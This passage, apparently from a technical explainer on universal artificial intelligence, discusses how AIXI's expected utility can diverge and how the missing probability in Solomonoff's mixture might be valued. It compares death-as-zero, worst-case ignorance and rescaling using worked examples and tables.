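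M gives no such guarantee, because some programs yield enormous utility only for A and others only for B. Suppose the weighted differences from these programs are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. The running totals are 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0 and so on, with no limit. Grouping the terms in pairs gives 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which suggests that the options are equally good. Leaving the first term on its own and pairing the rest gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which suggests that A is infinitely better. With M's actual weights, the opposing terms would be far larger and would probably not match exactly.

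Sometimes the difference between two options is infinite but has a clear sign. Suppose the nth hypothesis has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and if it is true, option A yields 3ⁿ units and option B yields 2ⁿ. A is better under every hypothesis. The weighted differences are 0.5, 1.25, 2.375 and so on, and their sum is infinite. The agent rightly prefers A, but it would also give up any finite number of units to get it. If choosing A meant losing a million units, B would be better under the first 12 hypotheses, whose combined probability is about 99.98 per cent, and the agent would still choose A.

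No extension of the method can rank every pair of options without giving something else up. Suppose an agent tosses one coin until it lands heads, which takes N tosses, and tosses a second coin once.

| Option | Second coin lands heads | Second coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 2ᴺ | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 × 2ᴺ |
| C | 2ᴺ | 2ᴺ |

Options A, B and C each give a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, so they seem equally good. But A and B together always pay 2 units more than two copies of C. If a rule assigned a finite value to the difference between any two options, and these values added up consistently, A's advantage over C and B's advantage over C would sum to 2. The rule would therefore have to rank at least one of A and B above C, even though all three offer the same chances of the same prizes.

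### What the missing probability is worth

The expected utilities so far count M's missing probability as contributing zero, a choice that can change which option comes out best. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it will receive no more perceptions and take no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward forever.

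Wyeth and Hutter make this reading precise by proving that a semimeasure assigning probability 1 to the empty history corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes semimeasures the same way. The probability missing after a history becomes the probability that the history ends there, which brings the total to 1. The agent then needs a utility for each finite history as well as each infinite one.

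Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and propose treating it as ignorance instead. A program that stops producing output has simply stopped predicting, so the agent considers every way of distributing its missing probability over the possible continuations, which gives a set of probability distributions. The agent can then judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set, which for bounded utilities equals the Choquet integral.

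Wyeth and Hutter's example of a perilous environment shows how the readings differ. At each step, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2, and the reward equals the action's number. Action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always chooses 1 gets a discounted total of 1. An agent that always chooses 2 has a 2⁻ᵗ chance of receiving its tth reward. If the end is worth zero, its expected discounted total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 2/3.

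If the missing probability represents ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 at each later step, the lowest reward in the environment. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3. A third possibility is to rescale the probabilities, which treats the interaction as never ending and makes the same policy worth 2.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 1, all rewards lowered by 3 | Always 2, all rewards lowered by 3 |
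|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of experience, worth zero | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Lowering every reward by 3 should not affect the choice, because it normally lowers every option's total by the same amount. Under the first reading, it reverses the agent's preference, because the end of experience still counts as zero while every other outcome gets worse. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome and the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome and the agent seeks it.

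The worst-case rule does not have this problem, because the value of the worst continuation shifts with the other rewards. It agrees with the first reading when no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward, as in the usual definition of AIXI. It can also be easier to approximate. If the utility function is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate an option's worst-case value from below. When rewards can be negative, a program cannot always do this for values under the first reading. However, Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and they suggest that someone might find a principled way of rescaling.

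The choice of reading matters less as AIXI gains experience. Suppose one environment has a 1/2 chance of ending at every step and another is identical but never ends. Each step AIXI survives doubles the odds of the second environment, so after ten steps they are 1,024 times higher. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on its actual path approaches zero even if the true risk stays high, because it never observes its own death. Its estimate may remain high for actions it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, so the value assigned to the missing probability can still determine which actions it avoids.

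None of these readings makes expected utility converge when utilities are computable and unbounded. The programs that cause the divergence can print forever, so they lose no probability and contribute the same enormous terms under every reading. The worst-case rule can also create a new problem, because M loses some probability after every string. If continuations can be arbitrarily bad, any missing probability gives an option a worst case of minus infinity.
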